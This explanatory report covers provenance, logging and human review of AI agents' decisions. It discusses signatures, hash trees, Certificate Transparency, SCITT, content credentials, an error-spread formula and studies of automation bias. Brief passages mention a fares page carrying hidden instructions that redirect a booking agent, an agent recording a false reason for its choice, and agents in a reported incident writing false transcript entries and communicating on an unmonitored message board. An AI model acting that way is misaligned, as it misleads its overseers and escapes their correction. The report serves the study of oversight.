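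Even this check can miss an overspend. If the assistant hires three booking agents and gives each of them Maya's full permission, each can buy a $400 ticket that every permission in the chain allows, and Maya pays $1,200. To catch this, someone has to keep a running total of what all three agents spend.

The chain can break in other places too. Anyone holding Maya's unlocked phone may be able to approve a purchase as Maya. The booking agent might hand the payment to a third agent without recording the handoff. A fares page might contain hidden instructions that change what the agent does. The investigator will need a copy of the page as the agent saw it, because the live version may have changed.

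Some products already collect records of this kind. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each agent's run as a tree of "spans". Each span records one piece of work, such as a call to a model or a payment, and links to the work that led to it. The system packages these records as evidence for the EU AI Act's articles on logging, human oversight and transparency. Naik and colleagues work for the company that develops the system, but they say that logging does not enforce a policy, so the tree would show the $2,000 purchase without preventing it.

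### Signatures and hashes

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret number, called a private key, signed a particular message. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

A method called RSA shows how this works, here with numbers far too small to be safe. Maya's public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and her private key is 7. To sign the message "5", she raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

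5^7 = 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14

Her signature is 14. The bank checks it with her public key, by raising it to the power of 3 and dividing by 33:

14^3 = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5

This matches the message. If somebody changes the message to "6", the check still gives 5, so the bank knows something is wrong. Anyone who works out that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate Maya's private key. Real RSA keys therefore use numbers with hundreds of digits, which nobody has a practical way to factor on today's computers.

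Real messages are also longer than one digit, so the signer first uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32-byte hashes. The same data always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash. If the travel company changes "$380" to "$390" in a signed record, the hash changes and the old signature no longer matches.

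The signature identifies a key, but linking that key to a person requires other evidence. A thief who copies Maya's private key can produce signatures identical to hers.

### Hash trees

A signature doesn't stop the travel company from replacing its own records. The company could discard the record of the $380 purchase and sign another for $390. An outside log prevents this if the log's operator can't rewrite old entries without being noticed.

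Sentinel's audit trail would probably use a chain of codes, which also exposes alterations. But to connect an old entry to the newest code, a checker has to work through every entry in between. A hash tree makes this check much shorter.

Suppose the log has eight entries, and the purchase is entry 4. The operator computes a hash for each entry, H1 to H8, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. The operator repeats this step until only one hash, the root, is left.

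```
                    root
                 /        \
            H1234          H5678
            /   \          /   \
         H12     H34    H56     H78
         / \     / \    / \     / \
       H1  H2  H3  H4  H5  H6  H7  H8
```

The purchase is connected to the root in three steps:

H34 = hash(H3, H4)

H1234 = hash(H12, H34)

root = hash(H1234, H5678)

If the operator alters the price in entry 4, H4 changes, which changes H34, then H1234 and finally the root. Anyone who kept the old root can see that the log is different.

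To prove that the purchase is in the log, the operator sends Maya three hashes: H3, H12 and H5678. She computes H4 from her own copy of the purchase record and follows the three steps. If the result matches the published root, her record is in the log exactly as she has it. She doesn't need to see anyone else's record to check this.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, a proof for one entry among a billion needs about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 960 bytes, less than a page of plain text.

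The operator can also prove that it has only added entries to the log. Suppose the log had four entries on Monday, with root H1234, and has eight on Tuesday. The operator supplies H5678, and anyone who kept Monday's root can check whether the two hashes combine to give Tuesday's root. If they do, the first four entries haven't changed. According to *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, a proof of this type never needs more than 31 hashes for a log of a billion entries.

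An operator can still cheat by keeping two trees. It might show Maya one in which the ticket cost $380 and show an auditor another in which it cost $420. Each tree would pass every test on its own, and Maya and the auditor would discover the fraud only if they compared roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that users of their protocol have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

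### Certificate Transparency

The best working example of such a log covers website certificates. A certificate is a file signed by an organisation, called a certificate authority, to vouch that a public key belongs to a particular site. Browsers use certificates to tell a real bank's site from an impostor's. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates. Under Certificate Transparency, which was created in response, authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, where a site's owner can look for any she didn't request.

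One case shows the value and limits of the logs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the addresses of websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were for internal testing. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders. By then, one had been in force for more than three months.

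Cloudflare runs logs and offers its customers a service that monitors them. It still missed the certificates, because its system didn't raise alerts for IP addresses. The system also produced so many other alerts that staff couldn't keep up, and Cloudflare hadn't turned alerts on for all of its own domains. Cloudflare then mishandled the first two reports it received through its vulnerability programme. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it couldn't verify Fina's assurance that the private keys had never left Fina's control.

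The discovery was also partly luck. Many browsers reject a certificate without proof that at least two logs have recorded it, but most of the software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't require this proof. Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, and they would still have worked in any such software that trusted Fina.

That refusal by browsers makes Certificate Transparency enforceable. agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* reports that 16 certificate authorities made mistakes during recent changes to the logging system. Some or all of the main browsers rejected the resulting certificates and warned visitors that the connection was not private. Such warnings give an authority a strong reason to fix the problem quickly.

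For AI agents, a bank could do what the browser does by refusing any payment that lacked proof of logging. But many harmful actions involve no payment, and someone would have to find a similar checkpoint for each kind.

Certificates are also unusually easy to check. A site's owner knows which certificates she requested, so she can recognise a false one immediately. Maya can likewise recognise a ticket she never wanted. But if an AI system turns down Maya's loan application, she can't tell from a log entry reading "refused" whether the refusal was a mistake.

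### A general log for signed statements

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has extended the idea beyond certificates. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a design called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). The paper's examples come from software, including one in which a carmaker needs to know which components its suppliers used. The same format could hold statements about an agent's actions.

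In Maya's case, the travel company would sign a statement that a particular copy of its booking agent bought the ticket for $380 under her permission. It would send the statement to a "transparency service", which acts much like a notary. The service checks the signature and applies its own acceptance rules. It then adds the statement to a log and returns a receipt, which the bank can check without contacting the service. The service must record its acceptance rules in the log too, so an auditor can later see which rules applied when it accepted an entry.

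Birkholz and colleagues explain that a receipt proves the travel company made the statement, but the statement may be false. Because the company can also register some statements and withhold others, they say nobody should accept a statement without a receipt, which is the same rule browsers use.

The order of entries in the log can also mislead, because people may not register statements in the order they signed them. If the service registers Maya's permission at 9:04, the receipt shows that the permission existed by then, but not that she gave it at 9:00, before the purchase. The bank could settle this by requiring a receipt for the permission before it paid.

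The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track. Livingood reviewed an earlier version in *draft-ietf-scitt-architecture-20 telechat Iotdir review* and found it well worth pursuing, but expected that only later documents would show how practical it was. Many of those are still drafts. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related documents, more than a dozen of them about AI agents. These propose formats, several of which overlap, for recording what an agent did, who approved it beforehand and when a model refused a request. The working group had adopted none of these. Anyone can submit a draft, so the number is a sign of interest. The proposal closest to Maya's case, which covered payments by agents, was discontinued in August.

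### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a more mature standard, but it covers files rather than decisions. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes a content credential as a signed packet of information attached to an image, video, recording or document. It can record which tool made the file, how people edited it and whether AI was involved. If Maya's agent also booked a hotel, a credential might show that AI had generated the picture of the pool, but it wouldn't show why the agent chose that hotel.

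A program that checks the credential classes it as "valid" if the credential and the file are intact, and as "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's official list. The distinction matters because a forger can create his own key and use it to produce a valid credential.

Until recently, being on the trust list offered little assurance. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* reports that joining an interim version required little more than emailing a certificate. C2PA froze the interim list on January 1, 2026, and a product must now pass a conformance programme before its signatures count as trusted. By May 14, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and the programme had a queue.

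Other signs of adoption are encouraging but indirect. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which advocates for the standard, cites Google's Pixel 10 phone and a professional Sony video camera in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July. None of this shows how many of the pictures people see online still carry a credential.

Many pictures probably have no C2PA credential attached, because taking a screenshot or saving the file in a program that discards credentials can remove it. A missing credential is therefore very weak evidence of where a picture came from. C2PA suggests adding an invisible watermark, or storing a fingerprint of the picture, so that software can match the picture to its credential later. But forgers can sometimes remove or fake a watermark, and a fingerprint gives only a probable match.

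Quinn (2025) also notes that the standard's core specification has contained no references to personal or organisational identity since version 2.0, released in January 2024. A separate group now handles identity claims. A trusted credential therefore authenticates the camera or program, but proving who used it requires separate evidence.

### Three classes of provenance

Two of Orban's three classes of provenance are cryptographic and institutional. Cryptographic provenance is the chain of signatures from a record's origin to its present state. Institutional provenance is the assurance added by the signer's reputation, so a ministry's signature counts for more than a stranger's. Orban warns that a corrupt institution with perfect signatures is more dangerous than an honest one with poor signatures, because valid signatures make people stop checking.

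His third class, context binding, concerns whether a genuine record applies to the decision at hand. In his example, a government procurement panel receives an AI-generated application that cites a research partnership with "University X". The application has a valid C2PA credential and the signature of a recognised research council. The partnership was real but ended six months ago, and the claim still passes because every signature is correct. With context binding, software would compare the partnership's dates with the decision date and flag the claim before anyone scored the application. The same check would catch a first-quarter spending approval that somebody reused in the third quarter, or a regulator's approval for one country that an applicant cited in another.

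Orban presents this class as new, but he points out that much of the data for it already has a standard format. The World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) Verifiable Credentials standard has fields for a start date, an end date, current status and supporting evidence. The research council could have put the end date in the credential and changed the status if the partners had separated early.

Orban adds enforcement. His rules would make each agent pass the limits on to the next, and software would automatically compare them with the decision being made. The $400 limit and Friday deadline on Maya's permission protect her only if the booking agent receives them and the bank checks them. *Civilizational Metamaterials* proposes a trial of its methods in grant-review panels but reports no results, so it is unclear how often the automatic check would flag legitimate claims.

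### Truth, reasons and missing entries

A perfect log of Maya's purchase would leave several questions open.

| The record can show | It cannot show |
|---|---|
| The entry has read "$380" since the service registered it | The airline really charged $380 |
| The entry comes before another in the log | The events happened in that order |
| The travel company's key signed it | Who was using the key |
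| The agent's stated reason hasn't changed | That this was its real reason |
| This purchase is in the log | That there were no others |

To make recorded reasons more reliable, Orban would have agents commit to a structured account of their reasoning before anyone knows the outcome. He claims that this makes it computationally infeasible to rationalise a decision afterwards. It does stop an agent from replacing its recorded reason, but it doesn't ensure that the reason was true when recorded. The agent could record "cheapest direct flight" at 9:02 when it was really following hidden instructions on the fares page.

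He acknowledges this problem, warning that an AI system's explanation may be invented and advising checkers to focus on inputs, outputs and consistency. In Maya's case, an investigator with a copy of the fares page could check whether a cheaper direct flight was available. If one was, the stated reason was wrong, regardless of how the agent reached its decision. If not, the reason fits the evidence but might still not be the true one.

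The record's reliability also depends on who writes it. During the July incident at OpenAI, a small share of the agents' transcripts contained false entries. Software that an agent cannot tamper with could record the agent's actions more reliably than the agent itself, provided the software monitored every route through which the agent could act.

Unlogged acts are the hardest to find, and the best test is to compare the log with a record that somebody else keeps. If Maya's bank lists 41 payments by her agents and the log has 40, one payment is missing from the log. This works for payments because banks keep their own accounts, but it would not have worked for the OpenAI agents' message board, where nobody expected any messages to count.

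Finally, Maya's agent could obey every limit and still buy a non-refundable ticket for a trip she would probably have to cancel. Alglave distinguishes provenance from accountability, the ability to challenge a decision, and redress. Maya might be able to prove every detail of the purchase, but nobody would have to refund her unless a law or contract required it.

### Privacy and zero-knowledge proofs

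Certificate Transparency can publish its entries because website certificates are meant for public use. A public log of Maya's purchases would reveal where she travels, when she is away and what she can afford. Because the log is append-only, she couldn't have an embarrassing entry removed. A full record of what everyone's agents do would also be a powerful tool for surveillance.

SCITT reduces the problem by letting the travel company register a hash of the record while keeping the record elsewhere. The company could later delete Maya's details, leaving only the hash in the log. However, someone could work out a simple record from its hash by guessing. A price below $10,000 has about a million possible values in whole cents, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing prevents this. The log could still reveal how often the company registers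 statements and in what order, and outsiders could no longer spot a bad entry by reading it.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and you want to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them to you again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and you would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

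Mathematical versions of this can cover rules about data. In Orban's example, an organisation proves that it checked a watchlist without revealing whom it checked. The travel company could prove that the ticket cost no more than Maya's limit and that her permission hadn't expired, while keeping the price and destination secret.

Orban would use such proofs only to show that a process followed its rules. He would rely on recorded reasons, critical review and later outcomes to assess whether a decision was wise. He believes this division resolves the conflict between opening institutions to inspection and protecting privacy, because nobody would have to disclose a record's contents when proof of compliance was enough.

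A proof that the travel company respected the $400 limit is only as reliable as the data behind it. If the airline charged $420 and the company recorded $380, the company could still produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the airline or the bank would have to sign the price independently. The rule also has to be exact, because a computer can prove that a price is below $400 but not that it is reasonable. If Maya disputes the charge, somebody will have to open the record and look at the price, so the system also needs rules about who may do that and when.

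## Who reviews decisions that AI makes faster than people can check?

Software would have to make most of the first checks, while people reviewed the cases it flagged and a random sample of the rest. In experiments, people often miss an AI system's mistakes even when they have time to look for them. The checking software also makes mistakes, so somebody has to test it.

### The permit office

In *Civilizational Metamaterials*, Orban's environmental agency must check 2,000 applications a year instead of 200. That takes 80,000 hours instead of 8,000, so the agency needs 50 analysts instead of 5 if each works 1,600 hours a year.

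Orban gives each official three choices: approve an application unchecked, check it first, or wait. Let *p* be the probability that the application is sound, *U* the benefit of approving a sound one, *L* the loss from approving a bad one and *C* the cost of checking. The expected payoffs are:

Approve unchecked: *pU* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Check first: *pU* − *C*

Wait: 0

Waiting is the best choice when checking is not worthwhile (*C* > *pU*) and approving without checking is too risky ((1 − *p*)*L* > *pU*). The table below uses the invented values *U* = 50, *L* = 500 and *C* = 40.

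| | 90% of applications are sound | 70% are sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve unchecked** | −5 | −115 |
| **Check first** | 5 | −5 |
| **Wait** | 0 | 0 |

The official checks applications when 90% are sound but waits when only 70% are. A check takes 40 hours in both cases. The official waits at 70% because fewer applications turn out to be worth that time.

Volume alone therefore doesn't stop the office's work. Five analysts can still check 200 applications a year, while the queue grows by 1,800. Work stops only if applications also become less trustworthy, which Orban assumes will happen as AI outpaces checking. He also sets the payoff from waiting at zero, although a late permit can be very costly for the applicant. An official facing a legal deadline might instead approve applications without checking them.

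Orban calls the outcome in which everyone waits the "Freezing Equilibrium". In his model, an official's payoff doesn't depend on what other officials do, so reassurance from colleagues would not get anyone to stop waiting, but lowering the cost of checking would. If ten agencies received the same assessment and split the cost of one check, each agency's share would be 4 instead of 40, and checking would be worthwhile again even if 70% of applications were sound.

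Some decisions can't even wait in a queue for human review. Orban estimates that a person takes 0.2 to 2 seconds to make a single assessment, and expects AI agents to act thousands of times a second. At two seconds each, a person could glance at 14,400 decisions in an eight-hour day. An agent making 1,000 decisions a second would produce that many in under 15 seconds.

### When do errors spread?

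A bad decision does more harm if other decisions build on it. Orban offers a formula for whether errors will spread through an institution or die out:

R = β(1 − ρ)(1 − τ)(1 − γρτ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **R** | The average number of further decisions that one bad decision spoils |
| **β** (beta) | The average number of later decisions that one decision affects |
| **ρ** (rho) | The probability that information carries a cryptographic record of its origin and history |
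| **τ** (tau) | The probability that whoever receives a false claim detects and stops it |
| **γ** (gamma) | A number from 0 to 1 for how far the provenance check and the verification check overlap |

Suppose an institution starts with 100 errors, and R is the average number of further errors that each one causes. If R is 0.5, the 100 errors cause 50 more, then 25, then about 12, and the total never exceeds 200. If R is 1.5, they cause 150, then 225, and the tenth round adds more than 5,700. Epidemics grow or shrink by the same arithmetic. Because R is an average, the chain of errors that starts from a particular error can still end by chance when R is above 1.

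With verification alone, ρ is zero and the formula becomes R = β(1 − τ), so R is below 1 only if τ is greater than 1 − 1/β. This means reviewers have to stop more than 90% of errors when each decision affects 10 others, and more than 98% when it affects 50. Orban uses 10 for an ordinary hierarchical panel and 50 only to illustrate what AI agents might bring about. He says the real number is an empirical question.

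An institution can also reduce β by limiting how fast agents act, how far they may delegate, or which decisions they can make without a second approval. Cutting β from 10 to 5 lowers the required τ from 0.90 to 0.80, but the institution loses some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

The formula overstates how much provenance reduces errors. Orban plans to measure ρ as the fraction of submitted material whose origin can be verified cryptographically, and the formula then removes the same fraction of errors. This would be right only if verified material contained no errors. But a document with a valid signature can contain a false claim, and if errors are as common in signed documents as in unsigned ones, signing 70% of the documents removes no errors.

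### The flaw in the last factor

The last factor, (1 − γρτ), is supposed to account for the connection between the two checks. Orban argues that someone who can defeat the provenance check is more likely to defeat verification too, which is plausible, since a skilled forger may be good at both. But then more errors would get past both checks than if the checks failed independently, so R should rise, whereas in his formula it falls.

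Suppose β is 10 and each check stops 70% of errors. If the checks fail independently, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors pass both. If their failures have a correlation *c*, the share is:

0.3 × 0.3 + *c* × 0.3 × 0.7

A correlation of 0.3 raises it to 15.3%.

| | Errors that pass both checks | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Orban's formula, γ = 1** | 4.6% | 0.46 |
| **Independent failures (γ = 0)** | 9% | 0.90 |
| **Correlation of 0.3** | 15.3% | 1.53 |
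| **Perfect correlation** | 30% | 3.00 |

Orban describes γ = 1 as the limit of maximum correlation. If failures are perfectly correlated, however, the second check catches nothing the first missed, so R is 3, the same as with one check.

The factor would make sense for checks that compensate for each other. At γ = 1, the example corresponds to a correlation of −0.21, so each check is especially likely to catch an error that the other misses. A designer might achieve this by training reviewers to look for the problems that signatures miss. But Orban gives the opposite reason for the factor.

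Assuming that checks fail independently when they don't makes weak checks look adequate. With β = 10 and γ = 1, two equally good checks would each have to stop about 60% of errors if their failures were independent, but about 78% if their failures had a correlation of 0.3.

Orban tries two other versions of the factor and finds that all three lower the τ an institution needs. With β = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the required τ drops from 0.80 to between 0.57 and 0.77. He concludes that his guidance is robust, but all three versions assume that overlap helps. A correlation of 0.3 between failures would raise the required τ to about 0.89.

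His main prediction about the two checks can hold without the last factor, γ. He predicts that together they can bring R below 1 when neither can do so alone, and he attributes this to γ. But in the example, where γ is zero, one check gives an R of 3 and two independent checks give 0.90. A trial could therefore confirm the prediction without providing evidence for γ.

### A trial in grant panels

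Orban proposes a 12-week trial in 20 government panels that award research grants. The panels would begin with their ordinary procedures and switch to new ones in stages (a stepped-wedge design). Under the new procedures, applicants would have to document the sources of their information, and software would screen applicants for eligibility. Reviewers would record their first scores before any discussion and give reasons for them. Auditors would check a random sample of decisions.

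At weeks 4, 8 and 12, the researchers would plant harmless false claims in invented applications, so that no real applicant was affected. They would then trace how far each claim spread, for example from one reviewer's score into the panel's summary and then into the final ranking. The main outcome is the 95th percentile of this depth, which 95% of the planted claims do not exceed. Orban would not count a reduction as a success if decisions took longer or if reviewers did more of their work outside the official system.

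He calculates that 20 panels would give an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction, assuming a correlation of 0.05 between results within each panel. If the correlation is 0.10, he would need 32 panels.

Orban had not run the trial by June 2026, when the website for *Civilizational Metamaterials* described it as "proposed, not yet registered". The plan is also inconsistent. The paper assigns ten panels to the new procedures and ten to the old, but in a stepped-wedge trial all 20 eventually switch. The website gives a different main outcome from the paper, which is whether a panel's R crosses 1. Estimating γ requires results from all four combinations of weak or strong provenance with weak or strong verification, but the trial tests a single package of changes. The trial also can't test Orban's prediction that recovering after the new procedures are withdrawn takes more than three times as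 long as adopting them did, because no panel returns to its old procedures.

Grant proposals may be a poor place to plant errors. Research on Research Institute's *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (2025) describes an experiment in a Dutch Research Council competition for awards of 800,000 euros. A random half of the panellists saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the others saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Withholding the full proposals had no detectable effect on the rankings. If the text matters as little to panellists elsewhere, a false claim planted in it may not affect their decisions under either procedure, and the trial would find no difference between the two.

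### How well do people review AI?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount evidence against it. People who have it follow the software's bad advice and overlook problems it didn't flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the study does not measure how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

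Training in the limits of AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. After adjustment, that group's diagnostic reasoning score was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

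Other research is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive explains much of the effect. That doesn't explain the mammogram study well, because radiologists rate mammograms for a living, though no patient depended on their answers in the study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

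*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people also defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. It cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions and incorrect advice made them worse than they were with no advice. An official facing a 40-hour check has a strong reason to defer, and whether that does harm depends on how often the AI is right.

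Laws on human oversight rely on people being able to resist this bias. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a preprint about this duty, points out that the article requires a person who is able to override the system, not just one who is present. It also cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee injuries from scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Even if a company trains its staff and gives them a stop button, as the law requires, they may not notice when to press it.

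The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reports similar results outside medicine. Personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow a system designed to be fair as one that was not. The fair system reduced gender bias, whereas human oversight did not. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise warns that including a human is unlikely on its own to prevent wrongful outcomes, often because the overseer lacks real control over the system.

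### Code review at one company

Those experiments lasted hours and used invented cases. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

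The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company turned to automated review to keep up.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewed by at least one person** | 89% | 68% |
| **Reviewed by AI** | about 19% | about 84% |
| **Received a written comment from a human reviewer** | about 39% | about 21% |

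The percentages understate the increase in changes that people didn't comment on or review, because the total number of changes also grew. If the figures cover the same periods, then for every 100 changes at the start, about 39 received a human comment and 61 did not. By the end there were 310 changes, of which about 65 received a comment and 245 did not. Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number without a comment roughly quadrupled. The number that no human reviewed at all rose from about 11 to 99.

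The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after, but afterward approved roughly twice as many without comment. Orban's formula treats β and τ as separate numbers that an institution can set. Here, the share of work that received close attention fell as the workload grew, so a real institution may not be able to hold τ steady while β grows.

The developers did not freeze either. The company kept accepting about the same share of proposed changes. In Orban's model, people approve things blindly when a mistake would do little harm, and a software team can usually reverse a bad change within hours. A permit is much harder to undo once the plant is built, so the permit office might still freeze.

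He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught much of what people would have caught. But these measures miss service failures, unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, which makes it a favourable case.

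Orban also predicts that AI will speed up work within a unit and cause delays where the work passes to someone else. One result supports this prediction. Changes written with AI took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance. He and colleagues could not rule out that these changes were more complex in ways they did not measure.

### Software that helps reviewers

*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026), a position paper on scientific publishing, uses the term "verification debt" for the unresolved claims that pile up when new work arrives faster than people can check it. According to the paper, good prose and neat figures are also becoming weaker signs of reliability as they become easier to produce. The permit office has the same problem when all applications look professional. Software can help by showing reviewers which claims most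 need checking.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes rules for deciding which claims in AI-produced research a person should review. A person should look at a claim if the checking tools give conflicting results, if a test was inconclusive or if the claim has more than one reasonable reading. A claim needs less attention if several tools that work on different principles have all proved it. The framework also reserves "proved" for claims with a general proof or an exact certificate, and labels a claim tested on a few cases "checked on examples".

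*Beyond fabrication* (2026) measured how much such software can take over. Its checker tries to establish whether each number reported in a paper by an AI research agent came from the experiment that the paper names. It certified 23% of the claims in a sample held back for testing, and more than 90% of those certifications were correct. Most of the claims it couldn't certify were also traceable, so a person needs to check those claims before treating them as errors. Certification doesn't show that the experiment itself was sound.

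If a checker did equally well at the permit office, it would clear 460 of the 2,000 applications, and up to 46 of those might be cleared wrongly. The rest would take 61,600 hours to check, almost eight times the time the office has. Checking applications is a different task, so the real figures could be much better or worse. But even a checker that cleared 80% would leave 16,000 hours of work, twice the office's capacity.

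Software can also make people better at reviewing. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later randomised trial that used a newer version of ChatGPT and involved 72 physicians trained in AI. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three AI models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small. Because the group received both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped.

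Using models from different families makes sense because copies of one model tend to share blind spots. *Beyond fabrication* recommends a similar precaution for tests in which one AI system judges another's work. Because the pass rate depends on the judge, the paper advises testers to name the judge and, where possible, to add a second judge from another vendor or a fixed test that uses no AI.

Other aids have hidden drawbacks. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. But at the permit office, that would mean doing the 40-hour check first, so the AI would save no time. Explanations help only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Otherwise, they can increase over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* also tests whether AI reviewers over-rely on their own tools, using models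 that search software for security flaws.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), which presents two studies of people judging answers with AI help, concludes that it is hard to assist someone who knows that the AI is right most of the time but not always. Reviewers are usually in this position, which is a problem for Orban's plans. He wants verification to require people's attention only when something looks wrong, because they will otherwise work around it. As a rough guide, he suggests that they will tolerate about 5% extra work in high-stakes fields and 20% elsewhere. But people who look only at flagged cases will miss every error that the software fails to flag.

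### Checking a sample

A random sample can catch some of those errors, because it includes cases that nobody suspected. Its main use is to estimate how common errors are, and small samples are less reassuring than they seem. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) corrects an earlier version of its own claim on this point. If 30 checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 11%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The upper limit after *n* clean checks is approximately:

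3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

If the permit office spent all its 8,000 hours checking 200 randomly chosen applications and found nothing wrong, it could conclude that the error rate was probably below 1.9%. Up to 38 of the 2,000 applications might still be bad. To lower that limit to 1%, it would need to check 381 applications and find no errors, which would take 15,240 hours.

Sampling works poorly for rare disasters. If two of the 2,000 applications conceal a serious danger, a random sample of one tenth will miss both about 81% of the time. For such cases, the office would do better to check every application for the few features that could make a project dangerous, and to sample the rest.

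Random checks can also deter cheating, but the penalty has to be large enough to make up for a low chance of being caught, as with the firms tempted to skip safety tests. No penalty will deter a consultant who doesn't know that his AI system made up the claim.

### Who checks the reviewers?

Every reviewer, human or machine, can be wrong or corrupt, and so can whoever checks the reviewer. Orban accepts that this chain of review has to stop somewhere. He proposes four "trust anchors", which are meant to remain trustworthy because of how they are built, without another layer to check them.

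| Anchor | What it could do for the permit office | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrenched rules** | Require a supermajority to weaken the review procedure | A faction gains control of the constitutional process |
| **Distributed consensus** | Require several independent parties to confirm each check | The parties collude, or one of them gains control of a majority |
| **International treaty body** | Send inspectors from several countries | A great power stops complying |
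| **Competing auditors** | Let rival firms stake their reputations on finding errors | The auditors form a cartel |

Distributed consensus methods let a group of computers agree on an answer even if some of them send false information. The standard methods tolerate three such computers in a group of ten. But agreement shows only that the computers reached the same answer. If all ten use the same AI model to assess a permit, they may all make the same mistake.

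Competing auditors can fail even if they don't collude. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) distinguishes between evidence that satisfies a law and evidence that an outsider can check. An AI company may be able to comply by submitting its own documents and statements, while independent auditors lack the access to its systems needed to test the claims. Adding more auditors would not help if none of them had that access, and they might compete instead on price or on how little they demanded of the company.

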